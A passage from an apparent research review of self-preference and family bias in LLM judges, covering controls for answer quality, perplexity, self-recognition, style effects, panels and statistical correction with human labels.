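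The average across the four families is 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Part of that figure comes from the outside judges, who support a family less because they lean toward their own families. Same-family judges gave their families an average of 55.1%, compared with the 50% expected from a panel with no family preference, so a typical judge raised its own family's share by about 5 points.

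Human judgments provide some evidence that the family effect doesn't reflect a difference in quality. Awuni and colleagues estimated the effect on 248 comparisons where two human annotators agreed on a verdict. It was 0.370 in log-odds without adjusting for that verdict and 0.382 after adjusting for it. If same-family judges were simply better at spotting good answers from models in their own family, the adjustment should have reduced the effect.

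The size of the judges' self-preference is less certain than its direction. Removing the Qwen judge cut the average from 6.7 to 3.7 points. The judges also gave conflicting verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the texts changed, and counting these pairs as neutral makes the measured preference smaller. The average was 21.1 points on the pairs with consistent verdicts, but those pairs are not a random sample, and Qwen contributed far more of them than Gemma.

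Other studies disagree about how common family preference is. Żatuchin found no sign of it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with an estimate of −2.2 points, but one pair of related models is too little evidence for a general conclusion. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made the same fixed-family comparison with small Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges and found only small preferences. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether judges favored the company that made them and found no significant effect for any of seven developers. But that paper examined how models treat controversies involving their developers, and a judge could be unbiased about its developer and still prefer text from related models.

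Among the newer models, much of the apparent self-preference may really be family preference. Ansari and colleagues report that judges placed answers from their own family, including their own answers, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They say that they can't separate the two preferences, because each family average includes the judge's own answer. Their two averages do allow a rough estimate, however. Let x be the boost a judge gives its own answer and y the boost it gives the other model in its family, both relative to judges from other families. Then

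(x + y)/2 = 1.27

x − y/7 = 1.22

The second equation subtracts y/7 because one of the seven outside judges is the writer's relative. Solving the two equations gives x as about 1.39 places and y as about 1.16. If the family average weights every combination of judge and answer equally, a judge favoured its relative's answers almost as much as its own.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measure self-preference and family preference separately. Their judges decide whether a text meets a requirement that a program can check, such as containing no commas. Self-preference is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failing texts, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. The measure of family preference replaces the judge's own failing texts with those of related models. A ratio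 of 1 means no preference, and many judges scored above 1 on both measures when checking code.

These ratios can be large even when a judge makes few mistakes. GPT-5's ratio for its own code was about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. A judge that wrongly passes 2% of its own failed outputs and 0.1% of other models' would also have a ratio of 20, though both error rates are low.

Pombal and colleagues also had the open models in their study judge the same texts in different ways. Self-preference was clearly stronger when a judge chose between two texts than when it scored each text separately or checked each one against a list of requirements.

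## Separating self-preference from better answers and from uncertainty

To rule out that a judge prefers its own answers because they are better, researchers can look at pairs in which its answer is no better than the other, or is clearly worse. Even in these pairs, the judge may choose its own answer because it misjudges the quality, and it might make the same mistake if another model or a person had written that answer.

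### Answers that a program can check

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen and colleagues had 11 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models answer questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Each model then compared its answers with those of seven other models, from the very small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. It judged each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

Models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three kinds of task. They were also better at picking the right answer when only one of the two was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in such a mathematics pair, it was right 96.6% of the time, so most of its self-preference was legitimate.

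When Qwen's own answer was the wrong one, however, it still chose that answer in 86% of the mathematics pairs and 73% of the knowledge pairs. Both findings can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose Qwen wrote the correct answer in 960 of 1,000 pairs and the wrong one in 40. If it chooses all 960 correct answers and 34 of the 40 wrong ones, 97% of the answers of its own that it chooses are correct, even though it also chooses 85% of its wrong answers.

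Stronger models chose their own wrong answers more often than weaker models did, especially in mathematics and factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues see this as a safety problem, because a capable but overconfident judge may dismiss better answers from other models. But the 86% figure doesn't show that authorship mattered, because Qwen had failed to solve these problems and might have found the same wrong answer convincing if another model had written it.

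### Uninvolved models as the reference

*Beyond the Surface*, by a different team (Chen and colleagues), measures bias as the share of preferences the judge gives its own answers minus the share three reference models give those same answers. The reference models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, had not written any of the answers.

The reference models chose Qwen2.5-72B's answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 54.5% of the time. Qwen chose its own answers 52.3% of the time and Llama chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time, so Qwen undervalued its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama undervalued them by 4.5. Without the reference models, the difference between Qwen's and Llama's choices might suggest that Qwen slightly favoured itself.

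Chen and colleagues compared the reference models' preferences with people's on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. People preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time and the reference models preferred it 66% of the time, but people and the reference models agreed on only 74 of the pairs. The reference models seem good enough to detect large biases, but they are a weak basis for interpreting differences of two or three points.

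Small models had much higher bias scores than large ones. Against Llama 3.1 70B, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points and one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend larger judges. However, a judge that can't tell good answers from bad might choose at random and pick its own answers 50% of the time. If the reference models chose those answers 8.3% of the time, the judge would score 41.7 points without favouring itself.

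### Pairs of equal quality

A judge that chooses at random between two equally good answers will not score as biased. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues looked for pairs of equally good answers among 20 models' responses to 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

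They then calculated

bias = P(judge chooses its own answer in both orders) − P(judge chooses a given outside answer in both orders)

The second probability comes from pairs written by two other models, with one answer designated as the target. The table shows five of the 20 judges.

| Judge | Chose its own answer twice | Chose the outside target twice | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
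| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight judges clearly favoured their own answers, nine clearly favoured other models' answers, and three scored close to zero. A score near zero does not always mean that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.1 points, but position decided almost all its verdicts, and it chose the target twice in only 0.7% of pairs, whether or not it had written the answer.

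Under Yang and colleagues' definition, subtracting the second probability doesn't remove general preferences for a style or length, although they argue that it removes these too. Each outside pair counts twice, once with each answer as the target, so a consistent verdict always gives one success in two attempts. The second probability is therefore half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever style or length the judge prefers.

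Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer and always writes the longest one. It would choose its own answer in every pair and the outside target in half of them, for a bias of +50 points. But it might choose the same answer just as often if another model had written it. The positive scores in the table may therefore come from judges preferring a style that they also write in. A judge that writes in a style it prefers less would get a negative score.

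The answers were also only roughly equal in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point limit. Three experts grouped 1,000 answers, chosen to include many close cases, by quality and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. The main results held when the researchers made the limit stricter or looser, but the remaining differences in quality could still affect individual judges' scores.

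### Splitting the bias into two parts

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues examine whether judges choose their own worse answers out of self-preference or because they can't judge the question. They start with three quantities:

- Acc is the share of pairs in which the reference verdict favours the judge's answer.
- LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge gives its own answer when that answer is better.
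- ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when the judge's answer is worse.

The judge chooses its own answer with an overall probability of Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP. Subtracting Acc, the share it deserves, gives

Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

The first term is the credit the judge gives its own answers when they are worse, and the second is the credit it fails to give them when they are better.

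In GPT-4's verdicts on Chatbot Arena conversations, from Wataoka and colleagues, Acc is 0.876, LSP is 0.945 and ILSP is 0.576. The bias is

0.124 × 0.576 − 0.876 × 0.055 ≈ 0.023

This matches the 2.3-point gap between GPT-4's choices and people's. An ILSP of 57.6% is less alarming than it looks beside that gap, because a judge choosing at random would have an ILSP of 50%. To interpret ILSP, researchers need to know how often the judge would choose a similarly bad answer that it had not written.

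### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues measure this by replacing the judge's answer with another model's:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's answer.
2. Find another model whose answer was also worse than that same reference answer.
3. Ask the judge to compare its own answer with the reference answer, and then the other model's answer with the reference answer, each in both orders.
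4. Subtract the probability that the judge gives the other model's answer from the probability that it gives its own.

The difference should be about zero if the judge is equally likely to choose a worse answer whoever wrote it, and positive if the judge favours its own answers. Where several models gave worse answers, the researchers average over them.

They applied this control to four earlier studies, including both by Chen and colleagues, using 16 models and nine datasets. The table shows some of the results. The "other model" column is calculated from the two published figures beside it.

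| Judge | Task | Own worse answer | Other model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Programming | 29.6% | 28.6% | +1.0 points |
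| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model was almost exactly as likely to choose a worse answer when it was its own as when it was another model's. This is strong evidence that its 41.7-point score in *Beyond the Surface* came from an inability to judge answers rather than from self-preference.

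Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured on worse answers to this kind of uncertainty. When they control for it, about half of the earlier findings lose statistical significance, and 44% show no bias or a negative one.

The 89.6% average matches the 50 published results for tasks other than news summaries. Some of these reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured other models' worse answers more than its own. Counting each of those as 100% lowers the average to about 85%. On average, judges gave their own worse answers a probability of about 39% and other models' worse answers about 34%, which leaves roughly 5 percentage points of self-preference.

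The 90% reduction applies to ILSP, which is high for any judge that makes many mistakes. Methods that compare how a judge treats different authors, or how several judges treat one answer, already remove some of this error, so it doesn't follow that 90% of the self-preference they find is spurious.

### Whether the replacement answers are a fair match

Two answers can both be worse than a third and still differ in quality. This probably affected GPT-4's result on news summaries. The replacement summaries came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better than GPT-4's own. GPT-4 could then prefer them for their quality, which would hide any self-preference.

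Across tasks, judges whose answers won more often also tended to get replacement answers from models that won more often (a correlation of 0.85), which suggests that the answers were reasonably well matched overall. But mathematics and knowledge questions raise another problem, because two wrong answers can differ. A judge that answers C will prefer its own C to another model's B, even if it would rate another model's C just as highly.

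Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements with the same wrong final answer. Averaged over mathematics, knowledge and programming, three of the 11 judges still clearly favoured their own answers: Llama 3.3 70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9, with standard errors of about 2.5 points. The other eight judges had averages at or below zero.

This is the best evidence that some judges favour their own wrong answers for reasons beyond the final answer. They may prefer their own reasoning or style, which can differ even when two models reach the same conclusion. However, the samples of wrong answers are small. Qwen2.5-72B's main mathematics result, for example, is based on 20.

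### Whether guessing explains the medical results

In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than outside judges did. They might have been guessing on questions they couldn't answer.

A judge that ranked all eight answers at random would put its own in place 4.5 on average. Outside judges put GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in about place 4.7, so random ranking would give Sol a bias of about +0.2 places. Its actual bias was +2.94. Outside judges put Claude Opus 5's answers in about place 2.0, so random ranking would make it look biased against itself by about 2.5 places. It actually ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the outside judges did.

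Random ranking could explain the results for the two weakest writers, because any move toward the middle of the list raises a weak answer. Outside judges ranked Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at about 7.0. If that model ranked at random on one question in eight and otherwise agreed with the outside judges, it would show its actual bias of +0.32. Qwen 3.5 122B would need to rank at random on about a third of the questions. Random ranking would give the other six models a bias of at most about 0.2 places, well below what the study found. It also couldn't produce the average bias of +1.22, because gains for weak writers and losses for strong ones cancel out when every judge ranks at random.

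The design rules out random guessing as the main explanation, but not confident mistakes. Suppose Sol consistently favors the wrong drug for a condition, both when answering and when judging, while the other seven models recommend another. Sol would rank its own answer first and the outside judges would rank it lower, even if authorship had no effect on Sol's ranking. Researchers could test this by giving Sol another model's answer that recommends the same drug. If Sol ranked that answer just as high, agreement about treatment would explain the ranking.

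The bias ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, no more variation than chance would produce. This is weak evidence against gaps in medical knowledge as the cause. If the judges had large gaps in particular specialties, the bias might have varied more, although every specialty has both easy and hard questions.

The medical judges also show why scores can't replace rankings here. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It may score all answers strictly. A measure based on raw scores would have suggested that GPT-5.6 Terra was biased against its own answers.

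### Comparing with people and with other judges at once

Researchers can also compare a judge with both people and other judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more often a judge prefers answers from its own model or family than people prefer those answers, then subtracts the same difference for six control judges. This removes disagreement with people that all the judges share, for example because people undervalue a model's answers. Most pairs of judge and writer still showed a preference for the judge's own model or family.

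*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses a similar calculation for answers by Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3 and Sarvam-M. After subtracting human ratings and the average effect among judges outside each family, it finds no preference among judges for answers from their own model family. All three estimates are within 0.04 standard deviations of zero.

*M-GATE* (2026), a study of translation, suggests that self-preference depends on the judge. It used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to assess models from the same three companies. In their raw scores, the judges strongly favoured their own companies' models, mostly because those models translated well. After a correction for quality, only the Google judge showed a substantial preference.

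### Judging one requirement at a time

Taste has less influence when a judge only has to decide whether an answer meets a precise requirement. Pombal and colleagues gave 12 judges this task and calculated the ratio of how often each wrongly passed its own failed answers to how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. For writing instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but only two results were statistically significant. The effects were larger for code, where GPT-5's ratio was about 20.

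A model that programs well makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors may be harder for any judge to find. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them and recalculated the ratios within each group.

| Judge | All failures | Hardest to assess | Second hardest | Second easiest | Easiest to assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
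| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

GPT-5's ratio fell in every group but remained high in the first three, so difficulty explains only part of its apparent self-preference. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from the same company, showed no clear self-preference on the programs hardest to assess. Several of the other estimates are very imprecise.

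Even this control can't fully separate self-preference from a repeated mistake. GPT-5 may make the same error about what a program should do when it writes the code and when it checks it. Other judges could detect the error more easily if they interpreted the task correctly. Using another model's program with the same error, as Roytburg and colleagues did with wrong answers, would help distinguish the two explanations.

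Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with requirements written by people. Here the reference verdict was a majority vote of five models. After an adjustment for how generously each judge scored models in general, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more out of 100 than the reference did, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 more. Two Llama models showed no self-preference and were relatively strict with their own failures.

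Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for requirements about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. Judging whether an answer communicates well is more subjective than checking it for commas, so a judge's taste can affect the verdict more. Such verdicts are also harder for the reference models to settle.

### Accepting corrections

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. A program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction, such as writing entirely in capital letters, and that a small edit fixed the problem without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then decided whether to accept the edit, with the original conversation still in its context. A model from another family made the same decision in a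 new conversation.

The experiment covered 85 drafts by GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The model that wrote a draft rejected 15.3% of the valid corrections to it, while the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the study found no sign that models were more likely to reject valid corrections to their own text.

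The choice of comparison model affects this result. Writers in all four families rejected between 14% and 18% of corrections, but the outside models judging the same drafts rejected between 9% and 44%. The outside models that judged drafts by Claude and Llama rejected especially many corrections, which made those two writers look willing to accept them by comparison. Guey and Bougault conclude that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. Having every other family judge each draft would give a fairer comparison.

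The task also gave models little opportunity to show self-preference. A model that accepts a small correction keeps almost all of its own draft, whereas one that chooses another model's answer gives up its own text. A model could readily accept corrections and still favour its own answers in a pairwise comparison.

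## Why judges lean, and what reduces it

Researchers have proposed several reasons why judges favour machine-written text, or their own. A judge may find the text familiar, recognise it as its own, prefer the style, or have been rewarded in training for similar choices. These causes overlap, because a judge's own text is usually familiar to it and written in a style that its training encouraged.

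### Familiar text

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(token, given the tokens before it))

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if the probability is 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A model's own text usually has lower perplexity under that model than other text does, because the model wrote it by choosing tokens to which it gave a high probability.

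Wataoka and colleagues tested whether self-preference is really a preference for familiar text. For each pair of Chatbot Arena answers, they computed the difference between the judge's perplexity on the two answers. They then grouped the pairs by this difference and compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer in each group. Two Vicuna models, Koala-13b and an OpenAssistant model all responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. So did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a further test.

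The researchers also separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. If these judges favored their own answers simply because they had written them, those answers should have won more often.

GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference score, is missing from this test because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities. In the cases they looked at, its preference for its own answers seemed to be about style. For example, when a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. People preferred GPT-3.5's plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer.

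Familiarity could also explain why judges lean toward machine-written text in general. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that machine-written versions of passages had lower perplexity than the human originals in all 12 collections they checked. But Wataoka and colleagues' test used Chatbot Arena, where models wrote all the answers, so it doesn't show whether familiarity drives choices between human and machine text.

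Research on search gives some reason to doubt that low perplexity explains the preference for machine-written text. A retrieval model scores how relevant a passage is to a query, and some retrieval models rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, checked whether such models gave the higher score to the version with lower perplexity, meaning the one they found less surprising. The models did so about half the time or less, as if perplexity made no difference. One model that clearly favoured machine text scored the lower-perplexity version higher in only 46% of pairs.

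To measure perplexity, Xion and Nejdl had to attach a component from another model, which may have made the measurement less accurate. But Huang and colleagues also found only a tiny correlation between perplexity and relevance scores, −0.033 at its strongest, across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages. These models don't choose between two texts as judges do, but the results show that a model can favour machine-written text without simply favouring low perplexity.

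### Recognising its own text

The idea that judges favour text because they recognise it as their own goes back to a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts their finding that models could to some extent tell their own text from text by people or other models, and that extra training could make them very good at it. The better models recognised their own text, the more strongly they preferred it. Wataoka and colleagues point out that the study did not compare the models with human evaluators.

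Later results are mixed. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. When asked to pick out their own answer, models picked the one they seemed to rate highest. This suggests another explanation for the 2024 correlation, since a model that prefers its own answers would then appear to recognise them.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and found that most were less than 90% accurate at saying whether they had written a text. If a model wrote one text in ten, it could reach 90% by always answering no. The models also did little better than chance at naming which of the ten had written a text.

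*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) lists several studies that did find self-recognition. In one, Ackerman and colleagues found that the chat-trained version of Llama 3 8B could recognise its own text on a range of tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly. They also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that they could adjust to make the model claim or deny having written a text.

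Even reliable self-recognition would not explain why judges favour machine-written text in general. In Żatuchin's reanalysis, models chose other models' text over human text almost as often as they chose their own.

### Style and layout

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous. They then measured self-preference as before, relative to the reference models' choices. The table gives the results in percentage points, calculated from the published shares. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the larger or smaller model in the row next to it. "Instruct" marks the chat-trained versions.

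| Judge | Original answers | Attractive style | Humorous style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +3.3 | +1.4 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +18.7 | +7.2 | +7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +4.1 | +6.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.8 | −3.5 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | +2.0 | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +8.6 | +8.3 | +7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | +2.0 | +5.8 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | +8.4 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
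| Average | +6.5 | +3.7 | +3.0 |

Chen and colleagues highlight examples in which self-preference fell by roughly 30% to 60%, and the averages fell by similar amounts. But both 72B Qwen judges showed more self-preference after the attractive rewrite. With 500 prompts, changes of two or three points could be chance.

The largest reduction is also misleading. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answers 49.5% of the time before the attractive rewrite and 49.8% afterwards. Its score fell because the reference models chose those answers more often, 42.6% of the time, up from 30.8%. The rewrite made the two models' answers more evenly matched, and this judge may have been choosing almost at random throughout. Without this judge, the average falls from 4.7 points to 3.2 for the attractive style and 2.3 for the humorous one.

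Rewriting as a remedy requires an extra model call for each answer. It also removes differences that may matter, since people choosing a hotel may reasonably care how well its description reads. And if the original description was human-written, the judge would be comparing two machine-written texts instead of a human-written text and a machine-written one.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested layout separately by having five judges compare the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and bullet points. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose. The scores were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

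Two people compared 30 of these pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, the four judges with the highest scores chose it 73% to 97% of the time, which Soumik reports as 17 to 40 points more often than people. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With 60 human choices, the 57% has a standard error of at least 6 points, so the 17-point gap is uncertain. The 40-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but two people may not represent readers in general.

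Length had less consistent effects. When Soumik padded answers to almost three times their length without adding facts, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer version, Claude slightly favoured the shorter one and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

Chatbots often use headings and bullet points where a person would write plain paragraphs. If a study does not remove these differences, a preference for this formatting would look like a preference for machine-written text.

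### What the training rewarded

The clearest experiments on training data also come from retrieval models. Xion and Nejdl took models that had not yet learned from examples of relevant passages, trained them on different collections, and tested them on a mix of human-written passages and Llama 2's versions of the same passages. The table shows the results for one model, Contriever, on two collections. Each figure is the difference between its ranking scores for human and machine passages, as a percentage of the average of the two. Positive figures indicate a lean toward human text.

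| Contriever's training | Scientific claims (SciFact) | General questions (NQ320K) |
|---|---|---|
| Before relevance training | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO, a general search collection | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| The tested collection, human-written passages | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| The tested collection, Llama 2's versions | −57.1 | −49.7 |

Xion and Nejdl trained four models on the human-written and machine-written versions of each collection. In all eight cases, the model trained on the machine-written version leaned more toward machine text, or less toward human text, than the one trained on the human-written version.

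Training on human-written passages can also make a model favour machine-written text, as training on MS MARCO does here. Huang and colleagues found the same effect and offer an explanation. The passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words, and machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways. A model that learns to associate these features with relevance will therefore favour machine-written text, even if it saw none in training.

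Something similar could happen to judges if the answers people prefer in training data tend to be smoother than the ones they reject. The retrieval experiments make this plausible but don't test it, since judges are much larger models with a different task.

Chen and colleagues tested how training data affects self-preference in judges. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same set of conversations. Llama's self-preference fell from 10.5 points to 2.1, and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. But Llama chose its own answers about as often after the training (45.8%) as before (44.4%), while the reference models chose those answers about ten points more often. The shared training may therefore have made the answers more alike without making the judge any fairer.

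### Changing how the judge decides

Jeong and colleagues propose PRePair, a method in which the judge reasons about each text separately before comparing the two. This is meant to keep the sensitivity of direct comparison while reducing the effect of superficial features. PRePair improved results on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks appealing, and did better than separate scoring on MT-Bench, but neither benchmark measures a preference for machine-written text. The method also requires more reasoning for each pair.

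Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict also helped in Soumik's study. It reduced the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but both models still strongly favoured markdown.

Soumik then combined this reasoning with a list of scoring criteria and showed each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. On MT-Bench, agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement fell by half a point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and rose by less than a point for GPT-4o, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Flash cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, and Claude cost 1.5 cents.

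Better agreement with people did not mean less bias. Under the combined method, Claude's markdown score rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. The method also lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%, because it counted contradictory verdicts as ties and one answer in that benchmark is always better.

### Panels and consensus

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges. Suppose three judges choose the machine's hotel descriptions 4, 10 and 16 points more often than people do. The panel's average is still 10 points above people's. If c is the bias that all K judges share and d is the part that belongs to each one, the panel's average bias is

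c + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K

If the individual parts scatter around zero, their average shrinks as the panel grows, but the shared part, c, stays the same. As with human readers, a majority vote can enlarge a shared lean. If three judges each independently choose the machine's text with probability 0.7 for every hotel, the majority chooses it 78% of the time.

A panel therefore reduces self-preference more effectively than it reduces a general lean toward machine text. The three reference models in *Beyond the Surface* agreed with one another on 81% to 87% of pairs, but the panel matched human choices on only 74%. Inconsistent human choices could explain some of this difference, and so could preferences that the three models share.

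*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make judges' ratings agree more closely without using human labels. Ten models answered 500 prompts and judged one another's answers, and each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings. A small neural network then adjusted how much each verdict changed the ratings, and could turn a clear win into a partial one. Its inputs included how closely each answer resembled the judge's own answer to the same prompt. Training pulled each judge's ratings toward the average across all judges.

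On 100 new prompts, the average correlation between the judges' rankings and human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, and the spread between judges fell by 63%. The training is designed to reduce that spread, so the correlation is the more useful evidence, although it covers only ten models. The method requires every judge to answer every prompt itself, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the best judges may become slightly less accurate.

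They also acknowledge that the method could reinforce a bias that most judges share. Their own simplified theory shows why it can't remove one. In it, each judge's bias moves part of the way toward the average:

new bias = α × old bias + (1 − α) × average bias

With α at 0.5, biases of −12, 0 and +12 points become −6, 0 and +6, which halves the total absolute bias. Biases of +4, +10 and +16 become +7, +10 and +13, so the judges agree more, but their average bias is still +10.

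A psychological questionnaire for models provides some evidence that judges share preferences that people lack. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models about their habits. Then 151 people and three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated samples of the models' writing. No judge rated models from its own company.

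One of the five traits was responsiveness, which covers adapting to a request, structuring the answer and engaging with the user. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Differences in length and formatting did not explain this. The models and the judges may have learned a similar idea of what makes a good assistant.

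This evidence is weak. The difference between the two correlations has a p-value of 0.042, without correction for multiple tests. If there were no real differences, five independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 19% of the time. The judges also rated single texts, all of them machine-written. Contreras calls the result suggestive rather than established.

In the same study, the judges' combined ratings of each model's verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with its word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Checking whether the judges agree with one another would not reveal a shared bias like this.

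### Correcting the proportion with human labels

Researchers can also correct the judge's preference proportion afterwards, without changing the judge, by using a sample of pairs that people also judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, make this correction with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common something is from the results of an imperfect test.

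Let p be the share of pairs in which people choose the machine's text. The judge's sensitivity is the share of those pairs in which it also chooses the machine's text. Its specificity is the share of the other pairs in which it agrees with people that the human's text is better. The judge's observed share of machine choices includes both correct choices and mistakes:

observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

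Collecting the terms that contain p gives

observed = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + 1 − specificity

and therefore

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge compares descriptions of 2,000 hotels and chooses the machine's for 70% of them. People and the judge also compare descriptions of 200 similar hotels. People choose the machine's text for 120 of these, and the judge agrees on 102, a sensitivity of 0.85. People choose the owner's text for the other 80, and the judge agrees on 42, a specificity of 0.525. The corrected share is

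p = (0.70 + 0.525 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.525 − 1) = 0.225 / 0.375 = 0.60

The corrected share matches people's 60%, but it is much less certain than the judge's 70% looks. With o for the observed share, n for the 2,000 hotels, and m₁ and m₀ for the 120 and 80 labelled pairs, its standard error is approximately

√(o(1 − o)/n + p² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀) / (sens + spec − 1)

This comes to 8.4 points, mostly because of the small number of human labels.

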